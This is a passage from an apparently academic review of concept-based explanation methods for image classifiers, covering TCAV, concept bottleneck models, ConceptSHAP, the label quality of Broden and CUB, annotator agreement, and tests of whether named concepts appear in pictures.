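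The scores largely followed the networks' behaviour. As accuracy on wrongly stamped cucumbers fell, the score for "cucumber" fell and the score for the T rose. The network trained only on stamped pictures did not use the Z and classified any picture without a C or a T as a zebra, and the method gave the Z a score of nearly zero. TCAV also found no sensitivity to the Z in that network. In the other four networks, however, it gave the objects similar scores even though the objects' importance varied widely.

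All four of those networks classified at least 95 per cent of unstamped pictures correctly, so they did respond to the objects, and TCAV was not exactly wrong about them. But it could not show that the letters increasingly outweighed the objects. The Visual-TCAV scores are also incomplete, because they leave out negative contributions for networks with more than two classes. They therefore cannot show that a C counts against "zebra", which was half of that last network's rule.

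### Concepts built into the classifier

Another approach is to build a classifier whose parameters refer to named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train models of the form f(g(x)), where g turns a picture into concept scores and f predicts the class from those scores alone. Training requires pictures labelled with both the concepts and the class. For a task with 200 bird species, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Their bottleneck models misclassified 20 to 24 per cent of test pictures, compared with 17.5 per cent for a standard network. A user can overwrite a concept score and see how the prediction changes, although the bird in the picture stays the same.

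Few datasets have such detailed labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid needing them by starting from a trained network and fitting a CAV for each concept, using separate example pictures if necessary. A picture's score for a concept is the dot product of its activations with the CAV, divided by the CAV's squared length. They then train a new linear classifier on these scores, with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.

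In both Koh and colleagues' bird model and the post-hoc models, the last step is linear:

class logit = constant + Σⱼ wⱼ × cⱼ

Here cⱼ is the picture's score for concept j, and wⱼ is that concept's weight for the class. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, take wⱼ as the concept's importance for the whole class and wⱼ × cⱼ as its importance for one picture. They warn against ranking concepts by cⱼ alone, because the weights can greatly change what each score contributes. Here is an invented example for one bird and one species:

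| Concept | Score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid wing | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| White belly | 2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Black throat | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Yellow beak | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

"Solid wing" has the highest score but contributes little, and "white belly", which has the second-highest score, counts against the species. "Black throat" is the strongest reason in favour. "Yellow beak" is the second strongest because its score and weight are both negative, so their product is positive. A list of top reasons would include it, even though the model is responding to a low score for yellow beaks and the bird may well have a black beak.

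A positive score in a post-hoc model doesn't guarantee that the concept is present either. With the earlier vector (0.6, 0.8), the linear classifier labels a picture "striped" only if it scores above 2. A score of 1.5 is too low for that label, but if the weight is 1, it still adds 1.5 to the logit under the name "striped".

### When the explanation describes a replacement

The weights in a post-hoc bottleneck belong to the new linear classifier, not to the network it replaces, and the two can differ noticeably. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' original model was 70.1 per cent accurate, while the bottleneck with 170 concepts was 52.0 per cent accurate. They offer a hybrid that adds a second linear classifier working directly on the activations, which raised accuracy to 68.0 per cent. But the second classifier doesn't use named concepts,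 so the concept weights explain only part of each logit.

High accuracy doesn't show that the concept names are right. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks from meaningless random vectors. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as they added vectors, and bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random vectors.

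For example, suppose the original logit is 2a₁ + a₂, and someone arbitrarily labels the vector (1, 1) "striped" and (1, −1) "beaked". The scores are then a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. A linear classifier with weights of 1.5 for "striped" and 0.5 for "beaked" reproduces the original logit exactly for every picture. Its weights look like an explanation even though the labels have nothing to do with stripes or beaks.

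Some methods for discovered concepts turn the network's activations into concept scores, rebuild approximate activations from those scores, and pass them to the network's own head. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that the resulting importance scores describe this reconstructed predictor. Even if the importance scores add up perfectly to the reconstructed predictor's output, they inherit any disagreement between that predictor and the original network. For a linear head, the typical disagreement is at most the length of the head's weight vector times the typical error in the rebuilt activations.

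### Sharing credit among concepts

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats concept importance as a general form of attribution, so rules for scoring pixels can also score concepts. Kůr and colleagues compare three such rules. Insertion adds one concept to an empty list, occlusion removes one from the full list, and both record the change in the output. The third rule multiplies the gradient by the concept's score. Kůr and colleagues prove that all three give weight times score when everything after the concept scores is linear.

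Insertion and occlusion give different results when the response saturates. Suppose the logit is min(stripes + mane, 1) and a zebra scores 1 on both concepts. Insertion gives each concept an importance of 1, for a total of 2. Occlusion gives each 0, because the other concept is enough to keep the logit at 1. Neither total matches the logit's actual rise from 0 to 1.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging each concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be added. Stripes contribute 1 if they are added first and 0 if they are added second, so they get 0.5. The mane also gets 0.5, and the total is 1.

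Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply this idea to a whole dataset in a measure called ConceptSHAP. They first define the completeness η(S) of a set of concepts S. They train a small network to rebuild the activations from the scores for those concepts alone, pass the result to the original head, and measure how often it predicts the right label:

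η(S) = (accuracy with S − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

For m concepts, the importance of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

With two concepts, this is the average of what concept i adds on its own and what it adds to the other one. Suppose the imaginary head computes the husky logit as 4 × ears + 0 × snow, the network is always right, and chance is 50 per cent. Suppose also that the amount of snow alone gives 80 per cent accuracy, because most of the huskies stand on grass. Then η is 1 for ears, 0.6 for snow and 1 for both. The average is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 for ears and (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 for snow.

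Snow gets a score of 0.3 even though the head multiplies it by zero. The small network can use the amount of snow to estimate the ear activation, because the two are correlated in the pictures. ConceptSHAP therefore measures how useful a concept is for recovering correct answers, not how much the original network relies on it.

This measure captures combinations of concepts that a derivative can miss. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that outputs "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present, with each concept present half the time. With two concepts, neither helps predict the answer alone, but together they determine it, so each gets an importance score of 0.5.

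ConceptSHAP can be calculated for a single class by using only the pictures of that class. In a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, this version ranked a grass texture among the important concepts for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) argues that class-level methods such as ConceptSHAP and TCAV neglect the structure of individual pictures. The amount of computation is another difficulty, since m concepts form 2ᵐ sets, which is more than a thousand for ten concepts.

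All of these measures work on activations or concept scores. The causal concept effect instead compares the classifier's output on versions of a photograph that differ only in the concept. Other measures divide the variation in the output among concepts, or delete concepts to see whether the prediction changes.

| Measure | What it computes | One image or a class | Keeps magnitude? | What it describes |
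|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | Share of pictures with positive concept sensitivity | Class | No | Original network |
| Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity | Sensitivity added up along a path from a baseline | One image, or a class by averaging | Yes, but depends on the baseline | Original network |
| Visual-TCAV score | Integrated gradients, weighted by the concept's channels and map | One image, or a class by averaging | Yes, but only positive contributions if there are more than two classes | Original network |
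| Bottleneck weight | Change in the class logit per unit of concept score | Class | Yes, but depends on the scale of the scores | The bottleneck model, which in the post-hoc case is a replacement |
| Weight × score | Concept's contribution to the class logit, compared with a score of zero | One image | Yes | The bottleneck model, which in the post-hoc case is a replacement |
| ConceptSHAP | Average gain in completeness from adding the concept | A class or the whole dataset | Yes | A replacement that feeds rebuilt activations to the original head |

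## How can human judgement of a picture serve as a test?

People can test an explanation by judging whether its concepts are present in a picture, but researchers rarely ask them about each new explanation. Researchers usually compare its concepts with labels that people gave the pictures beforehand, so the test can be no more reliable than those labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, name Broden and the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB) as the two most common probe datasets, which are sets of labelled pictures that researchers use to examine a trained classifier.

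### Labels in Broden

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built the Broden dataset by merging five existing collections of labelled pictures. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. The others apply to individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a program rather than people labelled the colours, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

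The texture labels come from *Describing Textures in the Wild* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2013). The researchers chose 47 words such as "striped" and searched the internet for matching pictures. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for short tasks, voted on each picture. The researchers then checked about 200 of the pictures with the most votes for each word and kept 120.

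A striped picture may also be wrinkled, but asking about all 47 words for all 5,640 pictures would have cost too much. Cimpoi and colleagues therefore asked five workers about each of the most likely other words and assumed that the rest did not apply. They estimate that this method found every texture in at least 75 per cent of pictures and missed about a quarter of the textures in another 20 per cent. A picture without the label "wrinkled" may therefore still be wrinkled, because workers may not have been asked about that word.

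Most of the object and part labels come from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes. For *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), one expert outlined and named everything in each picture, adding new words to the list as needed. Six months later the expert labelled 61 pictures again, and 82.4 per cent of the pixels received the same label. The other pixels were split almost evenly among changes in outline, changes in name, and objects the expert left out in one round. In one picture, the expert called the same area "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. An explanation naming snow would pass a presence test against one set of labels and fail against the other.

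Two outside annotators differed from the expert much more, on 58.5 and 75 per cent of the pixels in 20 pictures. The first differed mainly because they had outlined fewer objects. Agreement is higher when annotators choose from a fixed list of labels. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), two different annotators labelled each of 30 street scenes and gave 96 per cent of the pixels the same label.

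### Labels in CUB

CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) had Mechanical Turk workers answer 28 questions about each bird, such as the colour of its belly. Each of the 312 possible answers is an attribute marked present or absent. Workers also marked how sure they were, or that the part was not visible. Wah and colleagues warn that these labels are more prone to error and subjectivity than the species names.

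The recorded position of each body part is the median of five workers' answers, but Koh and colleagues note that each attribute label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert. One worker might call a belly red and another call a similar belly rufous, a reddish brown.

Koh and colleagues deal with this by majority vote. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow pictures, every crow picture gets the label "black wings". They then keep only the attributes present in at least 10 species after the vote, which leaves 112. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) follows the same practice because the original labels are so noisy, but cautions that it can make models less fair.

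After the vote, a label describes the species rather than the photograph. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions where part of the bird is hidden, or where birds of the same species look different because of sex or age. A picture showing only a crow's head is still labelled "black wings". They set hidden attributes to 0 when they simulate a person correcting the model's concept scores, but they leave the species-level labels unchanged in training.

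In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species labels with the workers' original labels for the same 112 attributes. The two agree on about 82 per cent of picture-attribute pairs. Counting only labels that workers were definitely sure of removes about 45 per cent of the pairs but raises agreement only to about 84 per cent, so doubtful answers are not the main problem. In about 64 per cent of the disagreements, the worker saw the attribute and the majority vote removed it. In the rest, the species label is "present" but the worker did not mark the attribute, often because that part of the bird was out of view. Workers also made clear mistakes, such as describing a bird's body and tail when only its head was visible.

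For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023), 89 people relabelled some of the pictures, each answering all 28 questions for two birds. Instead of choosing one answer, they gave a probability to each answer they thought plausible. Most participants' probabilities matched the average labels for the species reasonably well, although the many answers that obviously deserved a zero, such as purple, inflate this agreement. Participants tended to give likely answers too high a probability and unlikely ones too low, and they rarely chose the obscure colour "buff" even when it fitted. Collins and colleagues point out that even an expert cannot say what a hidden tail looks like.

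Long lists of concepts make labelling harder. Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study recognised 71.7 per cent of the concepts in a picture when they had 8 to consider, but 56.8 per cent when they had 32.

Medical labels can be made more carefully. Koh and colleagues also used knee X-rays for which two radiologists graded the severity of arthritis, and a third helped settle important disagreements. But a single reader judged most of the individual signs, such as bone spurs. For patients who never reached a certain grade, nobody assessed these signs, and the researchers recorded them as absent.

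### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement can mislead because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Suppose two people look at the same 100 pictures and say whether each one shows stripes:

| | Second person: present | Second person: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First person: present | 30 | 10 |
| First person: absent | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 pictures, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Each of them answers "present" 40 times. If they had given the same numbers of answers at random, they would both have said "present" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and both "absent" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

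κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give.

The correction matters most for rare concepts. Suppose the two people both say "absent" for 90 of 100 pictures, and each says "present" for a different 5 of the other 10, so they never agree that a picture shows the concept. Their raw agreement is 0.90, higher than before, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05.

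This makes the 82 per cent agreement in CUB hard to interpret. If the species labels are "present" for a tenth of the pairs, close to the average Koh and colleagues report for each attribute, the figures above give a kappa of about 0.2. If they are "present" for a fifth, kappa is about 0.5. Neither value measures how well two people agree about the same bird, because the original dataset has only one worker's answer for each attribute in each picture.

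### The ceiling on agreement

If two people agree on 80 per cent of pictures, a method that judged pictures as well as a person would agree with either of them on about 80 per cent. We should not expect an explanation to match the labels more often than that, since people disagree about the other pictures.

This ceiling is approximate. If every picture has a correct answer and both people make random, independent mistakes, 80 per cent agreement means each is wrong about 11 per cent of the time. A method that was always right would then agree with either person on about 89 per cent of pictures. Combining several people's answers would raise agreement further, but only if their mistakes were independent, which would not be the case if, for example, everyone called rufous birds red.

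Bau and colleagues measured human consistency as well as their own method, which uses Broden to name individual units in a network. They showed people 15 pictures with patches that strongly activated a unit, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They considered only units for which a first group of raters had accepted a human-written description. At the last convolutional layer, a second group accepted 91 per cent of these descriptions, and raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels. The method's score is therefore best compared with 91 per cent rather than 100. At the first layer, raters accepted 82 per cent of the human descriptions and 37 per cent of the method's labels.

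A model that far exceeds the ceiling is probably predicting the labels in another way. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models predicted about 97 per cent of the species labels correctly, while the workers' answers match those labels only 82 per cent of the time. Some of that gap comes from workers' mistakes, so a perfect observer might do better than 82 per cent, but even that observer could not see the colour of a hidden leg. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model can get every species label right by recognising the species and looking up its attributes.

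### What agreement can prove

Even perfect labels would only tell us about presence. Whether the classifier relies on the concept is a separate question, so there are four possible cases:

| | Classifier relies on the concept | Classifier does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **People say it is present** | Naming it is correct and looks correct. Example: stripes on a zebra, for a classifier that uses stripes. | Naming it is wrong but looks correct. Example: snow behind a husky, for a classifier that ignores snow. |
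| **People say it is absent** | Naming it can be correct but looks wrong. Example: snow for a husky on grass, when adding snow would change the answer to "wolf". | Naming it is wrong and looks wrong. Example: snow for a husky on grass, for a classifier that ignores snow. |

A presence test can show whether a concept appears in a picture, but not whether the classifier used it. A program that listed obvious things in each picture without consulting the classifier would pass easily.

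If people don't see the named concept in a picture, how much that matters depends on what the explanation is meant to show. TCAV measures how the logit would change if the activations moved slightly towards a concept, so it can correctly give snow a high score for wolves standing on grass. But if an explanation of one picture attributes an increase in the logit to visible snow, and the picture has no snow, either the concept's name or the calculation is wrong.

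### When a true explanation looks wrong

When the wolf classifier labels a husky on snow as a wolf, "because of the snow" and "because of the pointed ears" would both pass a test of whether the concept is in the picture. Only the first explanation is true, but the second sounds more reasonable. Scoring explanations by whether people approve of the reason would therefore favour the false one and hide the fault that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

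A faithful explanation of a classifier that uses a shortcut should look wrong to people who know the subject. If it looks sensible, it has probably left out the shortcut. People's approval also depends on the quality of both the explanation and the classifier, so retraining the classifier to use better features would raise their ratings even if the explanation method stayed the same.

Comparing an explanation with a list of a species' typical attributes can cause the same problem. If a classifier distinguishes two black-winged species by their beaks alone, a faithful explanation would give black wings no weight, even though the attribute is on both lists. Aysel and colleagues treat annotators' labels as the ground truth in their tests, but they describe the tests as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is.

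The best reply is that a concept's score has to match what its name describes. If a score called "curved beak" does not track whether people see a curved beak, then "it relied on the curved beak" is misleading, however strongly the score affects the classifier's answer. Saralajew and colleagues argue that such a score may respond to other signs of the species. The rest of the model then learns to use it as evidence for the species, and someone who corrects the score after looking at the beak will not get the effect they intended.

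They found signs of this in a model in which each concept score depends on one small patch of the picture. When they trained it on species labels, the deciding patch was near the correct body part for 80 per cent of head attributes but only 18 per cent of body attributes. Many body scores depended on patches of the head, which is a good clue to the species. When they trained it on the workers' labels for each picture, the figures were 59 per cent for head attributes and 46 per cent for body attributes.

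This reply is right about names, so we can take an explanation at face value only if the concept it names is present in the picture. But the reply does not justify rejecting a concept because it is a bad reason for the classification. "Snow" meets the condition if its score follows the snow in pictures, even though snow is a poor way to recognise a wolf. If the score also responds to pale sand, the remedy is to rename the concept rather than discard it.

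### The eye-disease model

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (no disease) to 4. Doctors grade the disease by looking for particular signs, so Kim and colleagues could compare the model's TCAV scores with medical practice.

For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for one that they do not. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that the researchers label HMA scored relatively high, although doctors associate it with a higher grade and it was more common in pictures of grade 2 than of grade 1. This result would have done poorly on a test that favoured medically approved reasons. But the model often gave grade 2 to grade 1 patients, which suggests that it was misusing the sign. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the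 model to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

This is good evidence that disagreement with an expert can point to a fault in the model rather than in the explanation, but weaker evidence that HMA caused the errors. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that moving towards HMA would raise the grade 1 logit in most of those pictures. By itself, that would make the model more likely to answer "grade 1", not "grade 2". HMA would explain the errors only if it raised the grade 2 logit by more, and Kim and colleagues do not compare the two effects.

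Doctors could provide presence labels by marking which of the wrongly graded pictures contain HMA. If few do, HMA itself cannot explain most of the errors, although the model might still be mistaking something else for it. If most do, HMA remains a plausible cause, and the next step would be to remove it from the pictures and see whether the grades fall.

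## Are the concepts named as important in the picture?

Aysel and colleagues tested whether the concepts that post-hoc concept bottleneck models name as important are present in the picture. These models score a picture along a set of concept activation vectors and predict the class from those scores. In the bird model the researchers examined, the top-ranked concept was present in only about half of the pictures.

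They rebuilt Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model for CUB. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on the birds and, for each of 112 attributes, fitted a vector to its activations on 100 pictures with the attribute and 100 without it. Their version classified 59.1 per cent of test pictures correctly, close to the 58.8 per cent that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported. The original network, without a bottleneck, classified 75.4 per cent correctly.

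### Weights compared with species labels

The global importance metric compares a concept's weights with annotators' labels across all 200 species:

global importance of concept j = cos(θⱼ, Vⱼ) = (θⱼ · Vⱼ) / (|θⱼ| |Vⱼ|)

Here θⱼ contains the concept's weight for each species, and Vⱼ contains the extent, from 0 to 1, to which annotators said each species has the concept. Aysel and colleagues expected values near 1. The highest was 0.64, for "solid tail", and the lowest was −0.63, for "black eye". They also compared all 112 weights with the labels one species at a time, and got values from −0.02 for the spotted catbird to 0.48 for the Pacific loon.

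These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose there are two species, only one of which has the attribute, and their weights are 1 and −1. The cosine is 0.71. Adding 1 to both weights gives 2 and 0, with a cosine of 1, while subtracting 2 from the original weights gives −1 and −3, with a cosine of −0.32. All three versions predict the same probabilities, because each change adds the same amount to every logit. A low cosine may also be appropriate. If nearly every bird has black eyes, for example, that attribute does little to distinguish species and needs little weight.

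A second version of the metric uses each species' average concept score instead of its weight, and "black eye" then gets 0.82. But a concept activation vector leaves out the constant that sets the threshold for "present". If two species with an attribute average −1 and two without it average −3, the scores separate them perfectly, yet the cosine with the labels is −0.32. A third version multiplies weights by average scores, so it has the problems of both.

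### Top-ranked concepts compared with labels

The existence metric is easier to interpret. For each picture, it takes the l concepts ranked as most important and counts how many of them the labels mark as present:

existence = (number of the top l concepts labelled present) / l

Aysel and colleagues averaged this over the test pictures for three rankings. They base their argument on weight × score, the concept's contribution to the species' logit.

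| Ranking | Top concept | Top three | Top five | Top concept, correctly classified pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weight | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 48.5% |
| Concept score | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Weight × score | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 55.4% |

Ranking by weight or by weight × score beats chance, but not by a wide margin. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) sorts the 112 attributes into 28 groups, such as bill shape and breast colour. If each bird has one attribute from each group, 28 of the 112 are present, and an attribute chosen at random would be present 25 per cent of the time. The true chance rate is probably lower, since some species have none of the listed attributes in some groups.

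The 84.3 per cent for concept scores is less impressive than it seems, because a program that answered "black eye" every time would do about as well. *DiConStruct* (2024) reports that 83.75 per cent of CUB pictures show a bird with black eyes. For the top three concepts, the gap is wider. A program that always named the three most common of the seven attributes the paper lists (black eyes, a bill shorter than the head and a perching-like shape) would score about 63 per cent, compared with 80.1 per cent for the concept scores.

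From the accuracy of 59.1 per cent, we can also work out that the top concept by weight was present in about 26 per cent of the pictures the model misclassified, which is roughly chance. That makes sense, because the weights for those pictures belong to the wrong species. When concepts are ranked by weight × score instead, the figure is about 40 per cent.

### What the American redstart example shows

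Across the six birds that Aysel and colleagues show, the labels support 10 of the 30 concepts listed as important. One of the birds is an American redstart, whose throat is plainly black. The model's top reason for its classification was "white throat", and the rest of the top five were "white back", "plain head", "black throat" and "mainly white", so the explanation included both a white throat and a black one. The labels support none of the concepts listed for a brown pelican, which include a bill shorter than its head.

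Some of these cases may be double negatives, like "yellow beak" in the earlier invented example, where a negative weight multiplied a negative score. The model would then be counting the *lack* of a white throat as evidence for a black-throated bird, which is sensible. The mistake would be printing "white throat" instead of "throat not white". Aysel and colleagues don't report how many of the absent concepts had negative scores, although they could have counted them using their model.

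The labels may also account for part of the shortfall. Aysel and colleagues describe their labels as annotations of individual pictures, but the list of 112 attributes comes from Koh and colleagues, who gave every picture of a species the same labels. Saralajew and colleagues counted the disagreements between species labels and workers' answers. If the test used those species labels and a fifth of them are "present", we can estimate from these counts that someone who picked at random from the attributes a worker had ticked for each picture would score only about 54 per cent. A careful method could score higher by sticking to attributes that are hard to mistake, but the 49.3 per cent should not be read as though a perfect observer would score 100.

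The result shows that readers cannot assume the concepts in such a list are visible in the picture. Someone told that "white throat" was important will look for a white throat and often not find one, whether the cause is a misdirected vector, a double negative or a doubtful label.

### Location

The location metric uses a map of where each concept score comes from. At every position in the last block of activations, the program multiplies each channel by the concept vector's number for that channel and averages the products:

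map = (1/d) Σₖ cₖ × activationₖ

Here d is the number of channels and cₖ is the vector's value for channel k. The program enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and keeps the brightest twelfth, quarter or half. The metric is the share of the top l concepts for which this region contains the marked centre of the corresponding body part, such as the throat for "white throat". Aysel and colleagues could match 89 of the 112 concepts to a body part.

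A region placed at random would contain the centre about as often as its share of the picture. These are the results for the top concept:

| Bright region | Random placement | Class weight | Concept score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth of the picture | 8.3% | 10.8% | 14.9% | 13.3% |
| One quarter | 25% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 33.4% |
| One half | 50% | 52.3% | 54.5% | 59.0% |

Results for the top three and top five are similarly poor, and even their small advantage over random placement may come from maps that simply cover the bird. In one example, the map for "grey leg" covers a nuthatch's whole body, and in another, the map for "blue crown" highlights the area around a leg. The metric is also lenient in one respect, because it counts a "white throat" map that falls on a black throat as a success.

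However, a misplaced map doesn't prove that the evidence came from the wrong place. Saralajew and colleagues point out that one position in the late layers of a ResNet can draw on most or all of the photograph. A bright spot over the leg may therefore carry information about the head. Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that their maps may not show a concept's location correctly.

### Are correlated concepts to blame?

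Aysel and colleagues suggest that the vectors go wrong because concepts naturally occur together. Animals with hooves tend to have four legs and stand on grass, so a vector fitted to pictures of hooves may respond to legs and grass as well. It would then detect hooves on a cow whose feet are out of sight. They don't test this explanation.

The paper's examples only partly fit the explanation that the vectors respond to concepts that are merely likely to be present. Small songbirds tend to have both a perching shape and a short bill, so a vector for one could easily respond to the other. That might explain why the pelican was given the second of these concepts once it had the first, but not why it was given the first. The redstart is harder to explain this way, because a throat can't be both white and black. The existence figures are also evidence against the explanation. If the vectors constantly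 responded to concepts that were merely likely, we might expect the highest concept scores to be wrong often, but they were right 84 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell only once the weights were included. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because high accuracy on common attributes such as black eyes could be hiding bad vectors for rarer ones.

Better evidence comes from models that learn concept scores during training. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept refers to and measured how far the score fell, on a scale from −1 to 1. One model was trained on species labels and based each score on one small patch of the image. In this model, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts for those parts by only 0.135. This fits the finding, described earlier, that many of the model's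 body scores depended on patches of the head.

They also varied how much of the picture each score could draw on. They then measured how well a linear classifier could recover the species from the scores alone:

| Area each score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species recovered from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
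| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

For comparison, a classifier given the workers' answers for each picture identified the species correctly 37.5 per cent of the time. The ResNet's scores contained far more information about the species than the named attributes seem to, and most of the excess disappeared when the network was changed so that the scores could no longer draw on the wider picture. Saralajew and colleagues caution that this change may have affected more than the visible area.

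These results make the correlation explanation believable for post-hoc models, but the models differ in an important way. Saralajew and colleagues trained networks on species labels, so training rewarded a score for recognising the species. Aysel and colleagues fitted vectors to a network that had never seen concept labels. A direct test would take black-throated birds for which "white throat" ranked high and check the concept's score. A high score would mean that the vector responds to the wrong thing, and a low score would mean that the high rank comes from a double negative.

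### Why meaningless concepts can predict the class

None of this would necessarily show up in a model's accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks built from random vectors classify pictures nearly as well as those built from real concepts. They attribute this to the last classifier's ability to recover the original activations from the scores.

Take a layer with three activations in which a₃ always equals a₁ + a₂. Choose two arbitrary vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). The scores are

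s₁ = a₁ + a₃ = 2a₁ + a₂
s₂ = 2a₂ + a₃ = a₁ + 3a₂

These are two equations with two unknowns, so a₁ = (3s₁ − s₂)/5 and a₂ = (2s₂ − s₁)/5. If the original network's logit was 5a₁, a linear classifier can reproduce it exactly as 3s₁ − s₂.

Two scores were enough for three activations because the activations varied in only two independent ways. A real layer may have hundreds or thousands of activations that vary in far fewer independent ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations lie on a flat surface of m dimensions, m random vectors are almost surely enough to recover them exactly. If the surface is curved, the number of vectors needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of activations, and the last classifier may have to be non-linear. They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild real activations from random scores, and its error fell steadily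 as they added vectors.

Replacing human concept labels with much worse ones can leave a model's classification accuracy almost unchanged. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared a CUB model trained on human concept labels with one trained on labels from CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. The first model scored 0.69 on their measure of species accuracy and the second scored 0.68. The models' concept accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was 0.91 and 0.25. Guessing normally scores 0.5 on this measure, so the 0.25 is oddly low, and the gap between the models is more informative than the number itself.

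### Concept pictures of a different kind

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore check the concept scores directly. They call a set of vectors "faithful" if its scores match the true concept labels as closely as possible on the pictures the classifier is meant for. This differs from faithfulness as defined earlier, because a vector that tracked snow perfectly would be faithful in their sense even if the classifier ignored snow.

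An explanation can fail because its concepts were learned from unsuitable pictures. To measure this, they used the task of classifying artificial pictures, each showing a single object of known shape, colour and texture. They fitted concept vectors to four kinds of picture and compared them with the true directions, which they got by fitting vectors to the full set of correctly labelled task pictures. They also replaced the trained final classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

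| Pictures used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Cosine with true direction | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the task | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 0.97 | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 0.57 | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 0.47 | 100% | 21% |

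The trained classifier was perfect in every row. With abstract patterns, the vectors were 98 per cent accurate on new patterns but only 77 per cent accurate on the task, and the results with the fixed rule showed that their scores were unreliable. The failure in the second row is milder, because the vectors point in almost exactly the right direction and the fixed rule works. The 30 per cent of wrong answers there probably come from a misplaced cut-off between "present" and "absent".

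People who lack concept labels for their task can't compute these accuracies. Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a substitute based on a known result about learning from one kind of data and predicting on another:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept pictures + D/2 + other terms

They assume that one rule could identify the concept in both kinds of picture, which lets them ignore most of the remaining terms. To estimate D, they train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If it is wrong on a share ε of pictures, D ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). D is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. When D is 2, the formula allows the error to rise by 1, which is no limit. D is therefore useful as a warning that the error may rise, rather than as an estimate of the rise.

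D worked well as a warning, with a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual rise in error across pairs of picture types. Repeating the test with CUB and Broden gave a correlation above 0.85, though with only two collections to compare. In these tests, the pictures with the concept came from one collection and the pictures without it came from the other, as people often have to arrange in practice. A vector trained this way can learn the difference between the collections instead of the concept.

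### Labels made by vision-language models

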